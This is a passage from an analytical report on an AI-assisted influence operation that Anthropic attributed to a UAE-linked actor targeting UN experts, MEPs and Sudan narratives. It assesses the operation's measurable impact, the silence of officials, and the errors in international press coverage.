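The operation arguably even fits Category Six under Nimmo's 2022 wording, which includes a credible risk of an effect on diplomacy if that risk is detailed and direct. The actor had specific speeches, two named speakers and a particular UN session in mind. But it is unclear whether the actor could get the speakers into the room, and a speech of a minute and a half would rarely change a government's policy by itself. The argument would be much stronger if a delegation had cited the testimony or changed its position because of it.

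### Does AI-written influence content spread or persuade?

Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. State media reached the largest real audiences, since they already had radio stations, television channels and followers, but their results varied. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views, while other material went out on RT's international broadcasts. Claude's contribution in those cases was to speed up the newsrooms' work.

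OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. None of the five operations in its 2024 report scored above Category Two, and none seemed to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach by using OpenAI's models.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI was helping influence campaigns produce more material faster, whereas many researchers had expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated and convincing. The pro-UAE accounts that Jones studied fit this pattern, since they posted steadily for months but drew little attention.

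These findings probably understate what such campaigns can do. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still preparing material, so some had no time to build an audience. The findings also exclude undetected campaigns, which may include the most skilful ones.

High view counts can overstate a campaign's reach. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but the platform existed partly to create artificial engagement, and Anthropic could not verify the numbers. A sponsor who paid for such figures might think a campaign had succeeded when few real people had seen it.

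Even accurate view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), by the French think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that influence has to be measured as a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened anyway. For the June posts on Sudanese Islamists, researchers would need to compare people who saw the graphics with similar people who didn't. They would also have to allow for everything else those people read about the war, including open statements by governments that made the same case.

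No published study has done this for GTG-84002. The problem is wider than this case. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) warns that good policy is extremely hard to develop without ways to measure the technology's material effects.

### When the audience is a few officials

Counting platforms and communities suits a hashtag, which needs a large audience, better than it suits a private file on a UN expert. If one diplomat used the file to get the expert removed from a panel, the operation would have achieved something important without any public posts. The Breakout Scale might not capture this until the effect became public, and even then people might not connect the removal to the file.

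Anthropic recognised this limitation in 2025 after investigating the influence-for-hire service with more than 100 personas, and called for new frameworks to assess operations built around relationships and "community integration". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the same criticism of the scale and proposes a framework that covers community integration, individual conversations between people and AI, and information contained in the models. The framework could help researchers assess the UAE-linked account network, which may have tried to join existing conversations. It seems less suited to the speeches and files, which the actor used AI to write for a small human audience.

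For those, it would be more useful to know who received the text and what they did next. A briefing note might repeat a claim from one of the files, or a delegate might start quoting the false Sudanese witnesses. An MEP might drop a planned question about the UAE after a visit from someone who had read her file. Each of these would still need to be compared with what the person would have done otherwise, since diplomats and politicians hear similar arguments from many sources.

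The Category Three rating therefore applies mainly to the campaign's social media posts and does not show whether the testimony or the files had any effect.

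## How did officials, targets and the press respond?

The UAE does not appear to have answered Anthropic's report in public. AFP put questions to the Emirati authorities and reported on 11 September, the day after publication, that they had not immediately replied. As of early December 2026, no later statement on the case is known from the UAE's foreign ministry, UN mission or embassies. The ministry published a statement on 8 September, two days before the report, but it concerned another matter.

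There is no known public reaction from the UN human rights office, the committee that coordinates the Special Rapporteurs, the European Parliament, the Swiss authorities, Sudan's government, the RSF, the Muslim Brotherhood or the two organisations whose identities the actor used. Some of them may have responded privately or in local media.

### Why the UAE may have kept quiet

The UAE often responds to accusations about Sudan. *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War*, published on 17 November 2026 by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, described a UN report that met with "a long denial". The denial addressed the UN's findings, not Anthropic's.

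A government has more reason to answer a UN report than one from an AI company, because diplomats can quote a UN report in debates for years and the Security Council can act on it. Anthropic's case study names no official or ministry, so no individual had to defend themselves. A denial would also have drawn more attention to a story that most outlets covered only briefly. These reasons would apply whether or not UAE officials were behind the operation, so the UAE's silence is not evidence of guilt.

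Any complaint could also have been made privately. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX owns part of Anthropic, as The Intercept reported in June, but there is no evidence that anyone used that connection.

### Targets who may not know

Some of the targets may not know that the actor had a file on them. Anthropic published no names, and it doesn't say whether it warned the 18 members of the European Parliament, the journalists, the UN experts or the two organisations. Its chapter on surveillance says it shared intelligence with "industry partners and authorities as appropriate", but the UAE case study mentions only industry partners. Anthropic may have warned people privately, which would be sensible if publicity could put them at risk.

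Without a warning, the Swiss organisation could have read about the case and not realised that it was the organisation described. A rapporteur who had criticised the UAE might suspect that a file existed but could not confirm it.

Members of the European Parliament who worked on a resolution on Sudan might well want to know whether the actor had a file on them and, if so, who had read it. Lana Zaki Nusseibeh, then an Emirati minister of state, reportedly lobbied European lawmakers in 2025 before the resolution, which in the end did not mention the UAE, according to a Human Rights Watch press release of 3 December 2026. Ministers often lobby foreign parliaments, and nothing connects Nusseibeh or this lobbying to the operation.

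The press release was about Nusseibeh's candidacy for UN Secretary-General. In the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, she gained ground and only one permanent member opposed her. Human Rights Watch accused her of "undermining the findings of UN inquiries" while she was a diplomat. It recalled that she had called a UN panel's findings on Emirati support for the RSF "categorically untrue" and that her mission had told the panel flights through Chad carried humanitarian aid. It also warned that the UN's human rights mechanisms were "increasingly under attack".

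Anthropic's findings would have been an obvious example of such an attack, but the press release doesn't mention them, perhaps because it dealt with Nusseibeh's own record. The omission is weak evidence about the wider debate, but it suggests that the case had not become a standard argument for the UAE's critics almost three months after the findings were published.

### What the coverage led with

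Anthropic's report runs to 154 pages, and most news organisations led with topics other than the UAE. CNA opened with a suspected Russian hacking campaign and Chinese companies' attempts to copy Claude's abilities. The Reuters summary *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (Baptista and Vicens, 2026) started with conventional weapons. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) put spyware in Mali first. These choices were reasonable, since a missile programme is more alarming than speeches and files that may never have reached anyone, but they made the UAE case easy to miss.

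AFP and the news site Semafor each published a story devoted to the case on 11 September, but they led with different targets. AFP's English headline, which Al-Monitor carried, was about the UN experts. AFP noted that the campaign was aimed mainly at the Muslim Brotherhood, then set it alongside the UN mission's findings from the week before about the RSF's supply networks. This made the possible motive clear, but it also made the files on UN experts look central to the operation, when they were one of five lines of work.

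Costa Rica's La Nación also put the UN experts in its headline, *Emiratos Árabes Unidos utilizó IA para atacar a expertos de la ONU*, as did the Greek edition of HuffPost in *Anthropic* (Κολυβά, 2026).

Sergie's Semafor article led with the Muslim Brotherhood, which is closer to the mission in the doctrine file. But neither the headline nor the summary beneath it mentioned Sudan. Anyone who read only those lines would have thought the case was another episode in the UAE's long quarrel with Islamists, and would not have learned that the UN experts had criticised the UAE's conduct in a war.

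The Arabic-language news site نافذة مصر also led with the Brotherhood. Its 12 September article, *فضيحة مدوية.. الإمارات وظفت الذكاء الاصطناعي لاستهداف الإخوان المسلمين* (2026), called the case a "resounding scandal" in its headline and credited Middle East Eye for the details. The article was a news report, not a statement by the Brotherhood.

Al-Monitor's *Claude AI used for missile, influence projects in UAE, Iran, Yemen* (2026) treated the case as part of a regional pattern. The headline did not make clear which project involved which country, and Anthropic had linked the UAE only to an influence operation, not to missiles. By 15 September the emphasis had moved to Anthropic itself, and the summary of Al-Monitor's *Middle East confronts AI risks* (2026) described Claude as under scrutiny for creating national security risks.

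### Coverage inside the UAE

At least two Emirati newspapers covered Anthropic's report on 11 September, and both led with Yemen. The National, in Abu Dhabi, published *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (Harisi, 2026). Gulf News, in Dubai, published *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* (Abraham). The Gulf News article described a failed rocket test, mentioned five other weapons cases and quoted Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, but did not mention the UAE case.

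There are innocent explanations for this. Weapons development in Yemen is important news for Gulf readers, and AFP also covered it separately in *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026). Abraham relied on accounts by Reuters and the Times of India and may never have seen the UAE case study.

But the US State Department has found credible reports of serious restrictions on media freedom in the UAE, including censorship, according to The Intercept. An editor there would have had good reason to avoid a story accusing the country's officials of running a covert campaign. A single article can't show which explanation is right.

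### Errors in the coverage

Reporters had no access to the prompts or the finished documents, so most of what they wrote about the operation came from the same short case study. Some of it came second- or third-hand. For example, the Taiwanese report *Anthropic揭露阿聯酋影響力網絡 運用AI操弄蘇丹戰爭國際敘事* (方, 2026) drew on AFP and other foreign coverage. Several details changed in the retelling.

| What the coverage said | What Anthropic's report supports |
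|---|---|
| Anthropic disabled the accounts after it released the report (方) | It had already banned them |
| The network was "highly related" to Emirati officials (方) | "High confidence" describes how sure Anthropic is, not how close the link was |
| The network used AI to "spy" on UN rapporteurs (La Nación) | The actor compiled dossiers, and Anthropic mentions no hacking or interception |
| The files were meant to discredit the rapporteurs (AFP, in Portuguese) | Anthropic calls them "counter-accountability dossiers" and doesn't explain their purpose |
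| The testimony favoured "one of the two sides" in the war (AFP, in Portuguese) | It served "a party to the Sudan conflict", which could also mean the UAE |
| The actor compiled files on "UN officials" (Sergie) | Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, not UN staff |
| Influence projects took place "in" the UAE (Al-Monitor) | Anthropic doesn't say where the actor was |

The mistake about timing matters because it implies that Anthropic let the operation continue until the day it was publicly disclosed. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, so Anthropic imposed the ban by the end of that month at the latest. 方 also wrote of the accounts "used by the network", which readers could easily take to mean the about 300 social media accounts that Anthropic had no power to close.

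The word "spy" makes the accusation more serious than Anthropic's case study supports, because it suggests secret access to private information. A file on a UN expert could consist entirely of published articles and speeches. Anthropic put the case in its chapter on influence operations, not in its separate chapter on surveillance, though it may know more about the files than it has published.

Headlines in Spanish and Portuguese also blamed the UAE itself rather than its officials, though Anthropic's own heading invited that reading.

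### Investigations and official action

No independent investigation is known to have added facts about the operation. Journalists added background on Sudan, and AFP reported that its request for comment went unanswered. Nobody appears to have published the testimony, identified the front NGO or traced the money behind the account network.

There is no known official inquiry, sanction or platform takedown in response to the report. AFP's Portuguese story described the operations Anthropic had stopped as illegal, but the UAE case study does not accuse anyone of a crime or cite any law. Copying an organisation's identity might be an offence in some countries. Investigators would probably want a complaint from the organisation or the name of a suspect, and the public record contains neither.

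Governments were unlikely to do much about one short case study with no names in it, since even the leaked Alp Services files, which were much stronger evidence, led to little official action.
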